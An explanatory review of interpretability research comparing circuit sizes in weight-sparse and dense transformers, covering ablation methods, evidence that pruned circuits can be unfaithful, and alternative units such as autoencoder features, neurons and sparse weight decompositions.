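Gao and colleagues measured the kurtosis of residual stream activations, because channels there are rarely at exactly zero. Kurtosis is high when a channel stays near its average most of the time and occasionally takes extreme values, as a channel that responds to one rare feature would. Kurtosis rose both when they reduced the number of nonzero weights and when they increased the total number of weights. Both changes also make circuits smaller, so kurtosis rose as circuit size fell. Unlike circuit size, kurtosis can be measured without tasks, pruning or ablation.

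The other measurement tested whether nodes act like simple switches. Gao and colleagues restricted each node in a circuit to two values, one low and one high, and measured how much the task loss increased. If a circuit still works under this restriction, explaining it completely only requires describing when each node is high. Making the models wider generally improved the results, as it does for circuit size. But at a fixed total number of weights, models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test, even though they have larger circuits. The results were very noisy. Some nodes that failed the test were also fairly easy to understand, such as one in the bracket-counting circuit that takes different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

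Whether circuit size can be compared across models doesn't depend on the results of these tests. Circuit size could be comparable and still be an incomplete measure of how easily a person could understand a model. The conflict with the switch test matters more for the stronger claim that a model with circuits 16 times smaller is more interpretable in general.

### Why mean ablation should err towards larger circuits

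Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation can give the remaining nodes inputs outside their normal range, but argue that this should rarely make a circuit look smaller than it is. The ablated nodes' values make no difference unless the circuit depends on them, and in that case moving them to unusual values should harm performance much more often than help it.

Suppose the attention head that closes a quotation gets part of its query from 20 neurons outside a proposed circuit. Fixing those neurons at their means makes the query too weak, so the head attends less sharply to the opening quote and the task loss rises from 0.12 to 0.20. The search then has to restore some of the neurons to bring the loss below the target of 0.15. This makes the circuit larger than it would have been if the ablated neurons had stayed in their normal range.

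In the same appendix, Gao and colleagues answer two related objections to mean ablation. The first is that it can affect performance unpredictably. They reply that this probably adds noise and makes circuits look worse on average, so it is unlikely to make them look better than they are. The second is that averaging removes variation the model might rely on. They point to inverse pruning as a partial safeguard, because it shows that the model does depend on the nodes in the circuit.

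They also compared mean ablation with two kinds of resample ablation in early experiments. One was activation patching, which here means replacing a node's activation with its value on the paired prompt. This was substantially easier to pass, because paired prompts have so much in common. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. An ablated node that carries the name therefore keeps the right value, so a circuit can leave out the nodes that copy the name to the end of the prompt without penalty. Mean ablation removes the name, so the circuit has to include those nodes.

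The other kind replaces each ablated node's activation with a value it takes somewhere in the pretraining data. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test of proposed explanations, imposes this requirement among others. Gao and colleagues found it much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

| Replacement for an ablated node's activation | Information about the prompt that remains | Difficulty of passing |
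|---|---|---|
| Its value on the paired prompt | Whatever the two prompts share | Easiest |
| Its mean over the pretraining data | None | Intermediate |
| A value from elsewhere in the pretraining data | None, and random variation is added | Hardest |

Mean ablation is stricter than activation patching but more lenient than substituting random values from the pretraining data. Gao and colleagues call the loss of faithfulness from using mean ablation instead of the strictest option "not so bad", but concede that it is not a perfect measure.

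Their argument is plausible for a typical mask, since most accidental changes to a working computation make it worse. But the search keeps a mask that does unusually well, so its results could overrepresent the rare cases in which odd activations happen to help. Experiments are needed to show whether this happens often, because the argument only covers the average case.

Even if the argument is right, it supports only part of the 16-fold result. If the test is too strict, there is good reason to believe that sparse circuits are at least as small as they appear. The ratio could still be wrong, because the same strictness could inflate the dense circuits by more. For example, if mean ablation doubled the measured size of sparse circuits and multiplied that of dense circuits by eight, a true ratio of 4 would appear as 16. The argument would fully support a common scale only if the test inflated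 circuit size by about the same factor in both kinds of model.

### Interpreting weights one at a time

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), an ICML workshop paper, compares sparse and dense models by testing whether a short description can predict when an individual weight matters. The test uses general text rather than one task and does not involve finding circuits. The comparison covers two sparse models, one from Gao and colleagues and one trained on short stories, and two dense models, Pythia-70m and a counterpart to the sparse story model.

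The method sets one weight to zero and finds the places in a body of text where this changes the model's predictions most. A separate language model looks at these places and writes a short Python function that is meant to identify where the weight matters. For one weight in the model from Gao and colleagues, the function simply checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". The method generates 100 candidate functions for each weight, and scores each one by switching the weight back on only where the function applies:

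recovery = (loss with the weight off − loss with it on only there) / (loss with the weight off − normal loss)

A recovery of 1 means the weight is needed only in the places the function identifies. The method then switches the weight on everywhere except those places and calculates the same ratio, called the inverse. A good description has a high recovery and a low inverse, so its score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. The "import" and "from" function has a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0, which gives it a perfect score of 1. A function with a recovery of 0.9 and an inverse of 0.4 would score 0.6, because the weight also matters in many places the function misses.

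A weight counts as interpretable if its score is at least 0.75. The function may apply to at most half of all positions, since otherwise it could get high recovery just by applying almost everywhere. A random function that applies to half the positions would score about 0.5. The method picks the best function on one set of text and then tests it on text the language model hasn't seen.

In the workshop version, 17–35% of nonzero weights were interpretable in the sparse models, compared with 5–9% in the dense ones. A longer version from July 2026 tests each description on ten separate samples of new text and requires the score to be reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get. This lowers the rate to 12–31% in the sparse models and to nearly zero in the dense ones.

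| Version | Sparse models | Dense models |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop abstract | 17–35% | 5–9% |
| July 2026 | 12–31% | Nearly 0% |

When the text was resampled, about 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted in the sparse models, but only 47% did in Pythia-70m. A good score in Pythia-70m therefore often depended on which text was sampled.

This is useful corroboration because it avoids the main worry about mean ablation. The test turns off only one weight at a time, so the rest of the network stays close to its normal state, and it doesn't search over masks, which could find an accidental solution. The most informative comparison is between the two story models, which share an architecture and training data. The sparse one has the higher rate under every threshold and every language model tried. The percentages are less certain, since using a different language model to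 write the functions changed them by up to about 30 percentage points.

The result concerns when a weight matters, which is only part of what it does, and it can't confirm the factor of 16. The functions also use mainly a few nearby tokens, so weights with subtler roles count as uninterpretable. Dense models are at a further disadvantage because their individual weights tend to have smaller effects, which are hard to tell from noise. But that doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, since the descriptions for dense models held up less well on new text even among weights with larger effects.

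## The case that a small, accurate circuit can misdescribe the model

Gao and colleagues argue that ablation should rarely make a circuit look smaller than it is, because unusual activations usually harm performance. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a February 2026 post, Jacob Drori examined whether a search can find the exceptions. He trained his own weight-sparse models, mostly reproduced the finding that they have smaller circuits, and compared the circuits with the models they came from. Several circuits performed their tasks accurately but did so differently from the full model.

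### A replication in two-layer models

Drori trained each model on 2 billion tokens of SimpleStories, a collection of short stories. All the models have two layers, and the sparse ones are much wider than the dense one.

| Residual channels | Share of weights that are nonzero | Number of nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | All (dense model) | 1.4 million |
| 1,024 | 1 in 64 | 0.5 million |
| 3,072 | 1 in 200 | 1.3 million |
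| 4,096 | 1 in 500 | 0.9 million |

He used three tasks in plain English. In the pronoun task, a prompt such as "when leo ran to the beach," should continue with "he", and a similar prompt about Mia with "she". The second task is a simpler version of the Mary-and-John task. The prompt "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" should continue with "him", because the pronoun refers to the first person named. The third task is to decide whether a short sentence ends in a question mark, as in "why do you want that key", or a full stop, as in "that is why I want the key".

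Drori's pruning method closely follows that of Gao and colleagues, but he measures circuit size in nodes instead of edges and sets ablated nodes to zero instead of to their means.

On the pronoun and two-name tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at a given task loss. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the reduction was smaller. This is a rough replication because the models differ in their number of nonzero weights, but comparing nodes is still useful because node counts don't depend directly on that number.

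The circuits also looked easy to understand. In the question circuit, an attention head reads a value that is positive on words such as "do" and "why" and negative on pronouns. The head attends more strongly to earlier words, so its output is positive for "do you" and negative for "you do". The circuit can therefore recognise a question by its word order. Drori suspects that this explanation is incomplete, because attention declines only roughly with position. He also based it on activations from the pruned model, and the full model's activations differed in some cases.

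### Creating a behaviour by removing parts

Two earlier studies of vision models, cited by Drori, had already given a reason to distrust masks, because similar masking methods achieved good performance even on networks with random weights. One reader of his post compared this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a randomly initialised network contains small subnetworks that can learn a task well when trained by themselves. In the vision studies, however, choosing which parts to keep was enough, without training the weights.

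Choosing which random weights to keep can fit a task, just as training them can. Suppose four random weights are 0.7, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.9, and a task needs a total of 0.5. Keeping the first three gives exactly that. Any target between −1.3 and 0.9 is within 0.1 of the sum of one of the 16 possible subsets. More weights usually make a closer match possible.

To see whether pruning could do something similar in a trained language model, Drori changed the pronoun task into nonsense. The target became "is" after a prompt about a male name and "when" after one about a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". About 30 nodes were enough to bring the task loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% on the target word. The ordinary pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. In both tasks the target had to be more probable than every other token in the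 vocabulary, so ranking "is" and "when" correctly against each other wasn't enough.

The full model may use part of the nonsense circuit. It has to distinguish male from female names to choose pronouns, and the search could have kept that computation and connected it to different words. But a model trained on ordinary stories is very unlikely to continue these prompts with "is" and "when" in this pattern. So a circuit can be sufficient for a task that the full model does not perform.

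Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task takes more nodes than the real one. Nonsense tasks could serve as a baseline, since a circuit for a real task is more credible if it is much smaller than one for a comparable nonsense task. Here the difference is only about threefold, and Drori considers 30 nodes worryingly few.

A rough calculation, which comes from neither Drori nor Gao and colleagues, shows how much freedom the search has. The number of ways to choose k nodes from N, expressed in bits, is

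log₂ (N choose k)

There are about 2^191 ways to choose 30 nodes from 1,000, so the choice can encode about 191 bits of information. Choosing 30 from 10,000 can encode about 291 bits. Specifying which of two words should follow each of the ten names in the pronoun task takes only 10 bits.

In a search for a 30-node circuit, each doubling of the number of available nodes adds about 30 bits of choice, one per node. Drori's widest sparse model has 32 times as many residual channels as his dense model. If its total number of nodes is also 32 times as large, the search has about 150 more bits of choice in the sparse model. Sparse models are usually wider than the dense models they are compared with, so a search may be more likely to find a small accidental solution in them. That would make sparse circuits look smaller for a reason unrelated to how the models normally work.

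These figures are only an upper bound on the search's freedom, because most masks would do nothing useful, especially in a very sparse model. Thirty nodes form 435 pairs, so if 1 possible weight in 500 is nonzero, a random set of 30 nodes would have fewer than one nonzero weight among them on average. The figures also don't show that the search uses this freedom. Running the same nonsense task on a wide sparse model and a narrow dense model with equal pretraining loss could test this. Drori does not report a result on the nonsense task for his dense model.

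### Attention patterns and nodes that change

Even when the task is real, the circuit may perform it differently from the full model. Drori's pronoun circuit uses a single attention head, in the second layer. In the full model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so in the circuit the head attends equally to every token.

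The circuit still works because the value nodes it keeps respond strongly to names and very weakly to everything else. Suppose a prompt has seven tokens, and a value node has an activation of 7 on the name and 0 elsewhere. The head copies a value of 6.3 if it puts 90% of its attention on the name, and a value of 1 if it attends equally to all seven tokens. The second signal is weaker, but it still comes only from the name.

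A reader of this circuit would conclude that the model does not need to locate the name before copying its gender. Drori, however, considers the missing attention pattern a crucial part of what the full model does. Not every pruned circuit has this omission, since Gao and colleagues' quote-closing circuit includes a key that marks the opening quote.

Drori also found nodes whose activations meant something different after pruning.

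| Node | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer node, two-name task | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Second-layer attention output, two-name task | At the last token, shows the gender of the first name | At the last token, does not depend on the first name |
| Second-layer MLP output, question task | Negative on questions and near zero otherwise | Does not show whether a finished sentence was a question |

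The first case is the mildest. If the node stays near zero on names of the other gender, it distinguishes male from female names in both models, and pruning has only shifted its values. The other two cases are more serious because the circuit relies on information that the node does not carry in the full model at the point where the task requires it.

A node can change in this way because the mask removes other nodes that it depends on. Suppose a node receives 1 unit from a question detector and −1 unit from another component whenever the sentence is a question. In the full model, these contributions cancel, so the node does not respond to questions. If the mask removes the second component, the node becomes a question detector.

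One commenter on the post, who had seen similar results when pruning a different kind of graph, suggested that the search could exploit cancellation more generally. It could remove many important nodes whose effects offset one another, leaving the right answer intact. These would be exceptions to the rule that unusual activations make performance worse.

Inverse pruning might not reveal that a node's role has changed, because a node can be necessary for a task and still contribute something different from what it does in the circuit. Comparing activations in the two models is more informative. Drori gives three clear examples but doesn't say what proportion of nodes change roles.

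Drori also scored circuits by whether they contained the nodes that matter most to the full model. He ablated each node separately, ranked the nodes by how much the task loss rose, and checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. Every circuit he examined scored poorly. But the missing nodes often had no clear meaning and were active on many inputs, so he suspects they mainly keep other activations in their normal range. A good explanation of the task might reasonably leave such nodes out, and he is not convinced that this score is the right measure of faithfulness.

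### Circuits that follow the wrong rule

The two-name task tests whether circuits behave like the full model on new prompts. For pruning, Drori used only prompts in which the two people have opposite genders. Choosing the pronoun that matches the first name gives the right answer on all of these prompts, and so does choosing the pronoun that does not match the second name. These two rules give different answers when both people have the same gender.

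| Start of the sentence | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, peter urged" | him | her |

Drori measured the probability that the 3,072-channel model gave to the correct pronoun when the only options were "him" and "her". The full model averaged 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender prompts. He then ran the pruning 100 times, varying the initial mask and the order of the data, and kept the 77 circuits with a task loss below 0.15.

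Many of those circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts. They followed the second rule, yet met the same target for task loss as circuits that followed the first. The full model would also score near zero if it relied only on the second rule, so its actual score of 0.81 shows that it mainly uses something else. The second name may still have a small influence, which would be consistent with the drop from 0.89. Pruning may therefore have kept only a minor part of the model's method.

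The choice of prompts is part of the problem, since the pruning data doesn't distinguish the two rules. Adding same-gender prompts would probably eliminate these particular circuits. But researchers can only add prompts to rule out the alternatives they think of, and the tasks Gao and colleagues designed could have similar ambiguities.

The variation between runs is itself a problem. Runs with identical settings produced circuits that behaved completely differently on new prompts. A researcher who ran the search once might find a small, readable circuit for either rule and be unable to tell from the task loss that the other existed.

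Passing a test on new prompts would not prove that a circuit is faithful. Georg Lange, discussing a related type of replacement model, points out that two models could multiply any numbers correctly by different methods, such as repeated addition and the method taught in school.

### How normalisation amplifies the surviving nodes

The normalisation step helps explain why so few nodes can be enough. Its usual form, layer normalisation, subtracts the mean of the activations, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*).

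Drori found that the residual stream after the last layer was smaller in pruned models than in full ones, so the final normalisation divided it by a smaller number and amplified whatever remained. In an invented example, suppose ten nodes in a full model each add 1 unit in the direction that favours the right answer. The stream also contains much unrelated material, so normalisation divides everything by 20. If the right answer's advantage over the wrong one, in logits, is 8 times the normalised signal, that advantage is 4.

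| | Nodes kept | Divided by | Normalised signal | Logit difference | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Pruned model | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Pruned model with the original divisor | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| Pruned model with the original divisor | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.13 |

Pruning removes eight of the ten helpful nodes, but it also removes most of the unrelated material, so the divisor falls from 20 to 4. The two remaining nodes then have the same effect as all ten did before. With the original divisor, the circuit needs five nodes to reach a task loss of 0.15. Someone looking at the two-node circuit would conclude that the model relies on two strong contributions, when it adds up many weak ones.

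Drori tested this explanation by freezing the normalisation. For each batch of prompts, he recorded the divisors in the full model and used them in the pruned one. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach a given loss, as expected if the explanation is right. The size of this effect on the circuits of Gao and colleagues depends on whether their pruning limits the amplification.

Freezing did not reliably make the circuits more faithful. It improved performance on same-gender prompts in the two-name task for the model with 3,072 channels, but made performance worse for the model with 1,024 channels, which surprised Drori. He still considers freezing right in principle because it prevents this form of amplification, but it does not prevent the search from finding the wrong rule.

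The contrast between the two models could be partly luck, because Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task, then used the best settings in all 100 runs. If those settings happened to favour one rule, they could have affected every run. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* notes that freezing is also an imperfect approximation, because it stops the scale from responding to changes in the network. That work removed layer normalisation from all the GPT-2 models, so repeating the pruning experiments without freezing should be possible, at least in dense models. A commenter on Drori's post proposed a similar experiment using models trained without normalisation from the start.

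### Whether zero ablation is responsible

The most important difference between this study and the original is the use of zero ablation. Drori compared zero ablation with mean ablation and found that zero ablation gave smaller circuits in all but one combination of model and task, often by a large margin, so he used it for the rest of the project. In hindsight, he thinks mean ablation may have given more faithful circuits, although the simple pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes.

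That is roughly ten times as many nodes as in the circuit he found with zero ablation. Changing the ablation method can therefore change circuit size by nearly as much as the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues report between sparse and dense models, although they count edges rather than nodes.

A commenter on the post was surprised by the result and wrote that their own group's experiments had generally shown the opposite. Diego Caples gives a reason to expect smaller circuits from mean ablation. In his work, the nodes are features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates activations into a larger set of rarely active features. Some features, such as one that indicates Python code, stay constant throughout a task. A circuit can leave these out under mean ablation, but under zero ablation it has to include those the task depends on.

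Drori may have found the reverse for two reasons, though both are conjectures. First, he forced many residual activations to zero during training, which Gao and colleagues did not do. Zero is therefore a common value for these channels, whereas mean ablation may set them to small constant values that they rarely have. Second, zero ablation may shrink the residual stream more than mean ablation does, which would let the normalisation step amplify it more.

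Some of Drori's findings would probably also occur with mean ablation. The two rules for the two-name task agree on every pruning prompt, whatever value replaces an ablated node. Fixing all of a head's queries and keys at their means also makes its attention uniform, because every position then has the same key. The nonsense result and the amount of amplification are harder to predict, since both could depend heavily on the values assigned to the ablated nodes. His experiments show that pruning for task loss can produce unfaithful circuits, but they don't show how often this happens under Gao and colleagues' procedure.

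### Faulty pruning or faulty models

Drori blames the pruning algorithm and says that his results are little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. A sparse model could have simple internal computations even if the algorithm misdescribes them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) provide some evidence for this in the longer version of the weight-by-weight study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They studied a sparse and a dense story model that Drori had trained, and found reliable descriptions for 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Faulty pruning can't explain the difference because their method doesn't use pruning.

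Abandoning pruning would not necessarily solve the problem. Drori expects attribution graphs, which trace the influences on a model's answer to a particular prompt, to be more faithful because researchers prune them without directly optimising task loss. He adds that someone should check whether they are. The 2026 paper *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines one tool for building such graphs, a trained substitute for a model's MLP layers. In a toy model whose true computation was known, the substitute could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. The result matched the model's behaviour but obscured how the model produced it.

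Drori proposes developing a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning algorithm so that its circuits score well on that measure, and then repeating the comparison between sparse and dense models. His existing checks cover only circuits from sparse models, so they cannot show whether circuits from dense models are more or less faithful than those from sparse models. A better algorithm would reduce the 16-fold difference if the current search finds more accidental solutions in sparse models, and increase it if the search finds more of them in dense models.

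## The case that dense models have small circuits in other units

Drori's criticism of the 16-fold difference is about how the search chooses nodes. Other researchers question whether those nodes are the right units to count. A dense model may do a task with a few simple operations, and its circuit may look large only because each operation spans many of the counted units. If researchers used units that matched the operations, dense circuits might be small too, which would make circuit size and mean ablation useful on ordinary models.

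Suppose ten neurons in a dense model all send the same pattern to ten channels, each neuron at its own strength. If each weight counts as an edge, this circuit has 100 edges. If we insert an intermediate unit that combines the signals from the ten neurons and passes the result to the ten channels, the circuit has only 20 edges and the model's behaviour is identical.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

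Marks and colleagues tried this on Pythia-70m. They trained sparse autoencoders on the outputs of its attention and MLP layers and on the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations x as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

Each v is a fixed pattern across the channels, each f is the strength of one feature on the current input, and b is a constant. The autoencoders have 64 times as many features as the model has channels, but training penalises feature activity, so few are active at once. The error is the part the features do not reproduce.

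The nodes in these circuits are features and errors at particular token positions. Marks and colleagues used attribution to estimate each node's effect on the task, kept the nodes whose effect was above a threshold and mean-ablated the rest. The tasks tested whether the model makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are" or "The athlete that the managers like does". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating a few features destroyed the performance, but it took hundreds of ablated neurons to have the same effect.

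Marks and colleagues measured these faithfulness scores only from layer 2 onwards, because early layers mostly respond to specific words and the test sentences contained different words from the ones used to find the circuits. The circuit they interpreted by hand, for verbs separated from their subject by a clause, had 86 nodes and an F of only 0.21.

The error nodes are a bigger problem for the node count. Each counts as a single node but contains as many numbers as there are channels, which Marks and colleagues say makes a fair comparison with neurons impossible. The errors made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations. Removing them from the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance, so the model was using information that the features had missed. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP layers did less damage.

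Later work kept the idea of features but used them to replace the computation of MLP layers. A transcoder learns to imitate one MLP layer, and a cross-layer transcoder can write to several later layers. Other groups have released trained autoencoders for larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2. All of these methods require training extra networks, and none of those networks exactly reproduces the original model's activations or outputs.

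### Neurons as the units

Arora and colleagues argue that neurons did worse in this comparison partly because researchers had counted the wrong ones. Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single channel, including the channels of an MLP layer's output. Those output channels belong to the residual stream, whose axes are arbitrary. The axes inside the layer are not arbitrary, because each neuron there passes its own sum through a function. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of these inner neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output channels.

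They used the same verb tasks, with 300 pairs of sentences for ranking the neurons and 40 for testing. The inner neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features did. A better attribution method, RelP, closed the remaining gap. The earlier method, integrated gradients, averages gradients over ten steps between a neuron's activation on one sentence and its activation on the paired sentence. RelP needs only one gradient calculation, and scores a neuron as

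(activation on the sentence − activation on its pair) × gradient

RelP calculates the gradient as if the model were linear around the current input. To do this, it freezes the attention patterns, the normalisation divisors and the part of each neuron's function that controls how much of the signal passes. Llama's neurons also multiply two sums together, which would lead to double counting. If the sums are 3 and 4, the product is 12, but multiplying each sum by its gradient credits each with 12, or 24 in total. RelP halves the gradient so that the credit adds up to 12.

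Arora and colleagues used the linear version only to choose the neurons. They tested those neurons in the original model, with all other neurons mean-ablated. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and according to the paper's abstract, about 100 are enough to control the model's behaviour on the task. Circuits made of neurons also performed well in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and using zero ablation instead of mean ablation did not change the overall result.

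This is good evidence that circuits made of neurons can be about as small as circuits made of autoencoder features, but it doesn't show that circuits in dense models are as small as those in sparse models. Only MLP neurons count as nodes here, and the attention layers keep running outside the circuit, so the 200 neurons leave out much of how the model carries information from the subject to the verb. The circuits of Gao and colleagues include attention channels and already use inner MLP neurons, so the hundredfold reduction can't simply be applied to their dense-model circuits.

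A circuit with few neurons can still have many edges. Starting with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. These edges are estimated influences between neurons at particular positions, whereas Gao and colleagues count weights, so the two figures are not on the same scale. Arora and colleagues also say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

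### Steering a two-step answer

A small circuit is more convincing if changing its parts has the effects that its explanation predicts. Arora and colleagues tested this in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had used cross-layer transcoders to study the same kind of question in another model.

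For the Dallas question, attribution selected 257 neurons, not counting 12 that Arora and colleagues had removed by hand because they were active on every dataset. They then picked 23 neurons that had meaningful descriptions written by another language model, and sorted them into six groups. One group responds to Texas, for example, and another makes the model more likely to name a capital. They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the concept of a state. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if the group represents the intermediate step.

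Changing the strength of a single neuron from the group that promotes capitals could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions in the dataset.

These interventions leave the rest of the network running, so they avoid the main worry about ablating thousands of nodes at once. They show that the chosen neurons influence the answer in sensible ways. But Arora and colleagues selected these 23 neurons by hand from 257 and chose one steering strength for each group, so the results don't establish that the neurons explain the whole computation.

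A test on 10,000 addition problems involved less selection by hand. For each possible final digit of the sum, at least one neuron had attribution scores that distinguished sums with that digit from the others very well or almost perfectly. As a check, the researchers also searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by other numbers. For numbers that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, the best neurons did little better than chance, so the search could not find a neuron for just any arithmetic property.

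### Rewriting a matrix as two sparse ones

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, create new units from the weights of a finished dense model. They take a weight matrix W and approximate it as the product of two matrices, A and B, that contain many zeros. Between A and B lies a row of intermediate units, each of which works like the extra unit in the example with ten neurons and ten channels. If h is the list of inputs, unit i computes

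zᵢ = h · (column i of A)

and adds zᵢ × (row i of B) to the output. The intermediate units are the nodes, and the nonzero entries of A and B are the edges. An entry in A connects an input to a unit, and an entry in B connects a unit to an output.

The method fixes the total number of nonzero entries and then looks for the A and B that minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over activations recorded on ordinary text. Finding the best solution is infeasible, so an algorithm from model compression improves A with B fixed, then B with A fixed, and repeats. Because the average uses real activations, the method tolerates errors in directions that the model rarely uses. A variant that needs no text makes AB as close as possible to W itself.

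To extract a circuit, Yan and colleagues first replace W with AB. To score each unit, they multiply its activation by the gradient of the task's logit difference, set negative products to zero, and average over the training prompts. They keep the highest-scoring units as the circuit. To ablate a unit, they replace its activation with its mean over the training prompts. They measure sufficiency and necessity on separate test prompts.

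Yan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on four tasks: the Mary-and-John task, continuing a span of years with a larger number, choosing a pronoun that matches a name, and completing the documentation of a Python function. They tested the Qwen models on all of these except the years task. In most experiments, they replaced only the matrix that turns an MLP layer's neurons into its output. The table shows how much the replacement increased the loss on general text at two levels of sparsity. At 50%, A and B together have half as many nonzero entries as W.

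| Model | Part replaced | Added loss at 50% sparsity | Added loss at 75% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | One MLP matrix | 0.0009 | 0.0083 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | One MLP matrix | 0.0012 | 0.0050 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | One MLP matrix | 0.0007 | 0.0012 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | One MLP matrix | 0.0007 | 0.0006 |
| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | One MLP matrix | −0.0004 | −0.0004 |
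| GPT-2 small | Both matrices of one MLP layer | 0.0040 | 0.0205 |

Yan and colleagues mainly compare sparse weight decomposition with transcoders and with VPD, which learns to split weights into components. They aimed to compare only replacements whose losses on general text differed by at most 0.001, but two of the baselines for the largest model fell outside that limit. At matched loss, sparse weight decomposition needed fewer edges than the other methods to reach the same task performance. It also needed less than 1% as much data to construct its units.

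### Where the smaller edge counts come from

On the task with years in GPT-2 small, under zero ablation, the circuit from sparse weight decomposition had 12,303 edges and the transcoder's had 184,320, about 15 times as many. The matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, and a transcoder feature can connect to all of them, which makes 3,840 edges. The transcoder's total therefore equals 48 fully connected features. At 75% sparsity, the average unit in sparse weight decomposition has 768 edges, so its circuit contains about 16 units. Fewer connections per unit account for a factor of 5 in the difference, and fewer units account for a factor of only about 3. The two replacements were not matched in how much they increased the loss, since sparse weight decomposition added 0.0083 and the transcoder added 0.0005.

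Yan and colleagues separated the effect of adding units from the effect of sparse connections by using factorisations that reproduce W exactly but have dense factors. These also create intermediate units, but their circuits needed more edges than those from sparse factors, though about as few units on some tasks and targets. Adding units is therefore not enough to make edge counts small, and the units must also have few connections.

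At 50% sparsity, the settings for GPT-2 small still give each unit an average of 1,344 inputs and 192 outputs, whereas the two neurons in the quote-closing circuit of Gao and colleagues have only a handful of connections each, which is why a person could trace them. The advantage of sparse weight decomposition was also less clear when Yan and colleagues replaced a whole MLP layer, as transcoders normally do. It often needed fewer edges, but the transcoder was competitive in several comparisons of units and of sufficiency.

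The sufficiency scores can also be misleadingly high, because only one matrix is tested while the rest of the model works normally. Yan and colleagues divide the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, without subtracting an empty circuit's score. Suppose the logit difference is 4 with every unit working and 3.7 with every unit in the matrix set to its mean. A circuit with no units then has a sufficiency of 0.93, although its F would be 0. This could easily happen on the Mary-and-John task, where most MLP layers can be removed individually with little harm to GPT-2 small. The necessity results are more informative, because removing irrelevant units can't cause a large drop in performance.

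In the most direct comparison with weight-sparse training, Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. The errors added up, giving a loss of 3.90. Training the nonzero entries further, without adding connections, lowered the loss to 3.44. A weight-sparse model of the same dimensions, which they trained from scratch with almost exactly the same number of nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45. The two models' circuits had broadly similar numbers of edges on the tasks with years and pronouns. On the other two tasks, ablating the circuits of the model trained from scratch hardly reduced performance, or even improved it, while ablating those of the rewritten GPT-2 did reduce performance.

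This does not overturn Gao and colleagues' result. About 32% of the weights in this sparse model's layers are nonzero, compared with 0.1% in their sparsest models, and it has no activation sparsity. Yan and colleagues also allowed only MLP neurons into its circuits, while the rewritten model's circuits could include units from attention matrices. The known circuit for the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads, so a search limited to MLP neurons may have missed the important parts.

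### A circuit for the replacement

When the units come from a replacement, the circuit may describe the replacement instead of the original model. A replacement matrix can preserve typical behaviour even when its weights differ considerably from the originals. In GPT-2 small at 75% sparsity, the replacement AB differed from the original matrix W by about 42% of the size of W, yet the loss rose by less than 0.01. The variant that uses no text reduced the difference to 37%, but was worse at predicting text at high sparsity.

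A replacement can also match the original's average loss closely but make large errors on particular inputs. An average increase of 0.0009 could be a tiny increase on every token, or an increase of 0.9 on one token in a thousand. If a task depends on such tokens, the replacement might perform it differently from the original. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that matched loss doesn't guarantee agreement on every input, and call their circuits local and non-unique. The units can change with the text used to fit them, the starting point and the level of sparsity.

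The extra training of the full replacement makes this concern more serious, because it rewarded only predicting text, not staying close to what GPT-2 small computes. The replacement seems unlikely to have learned a completely new method, since its connections were already fixed and the adjustments were small. Still, the matched loss of 3.44 is evidence of capability, not faithfulness.

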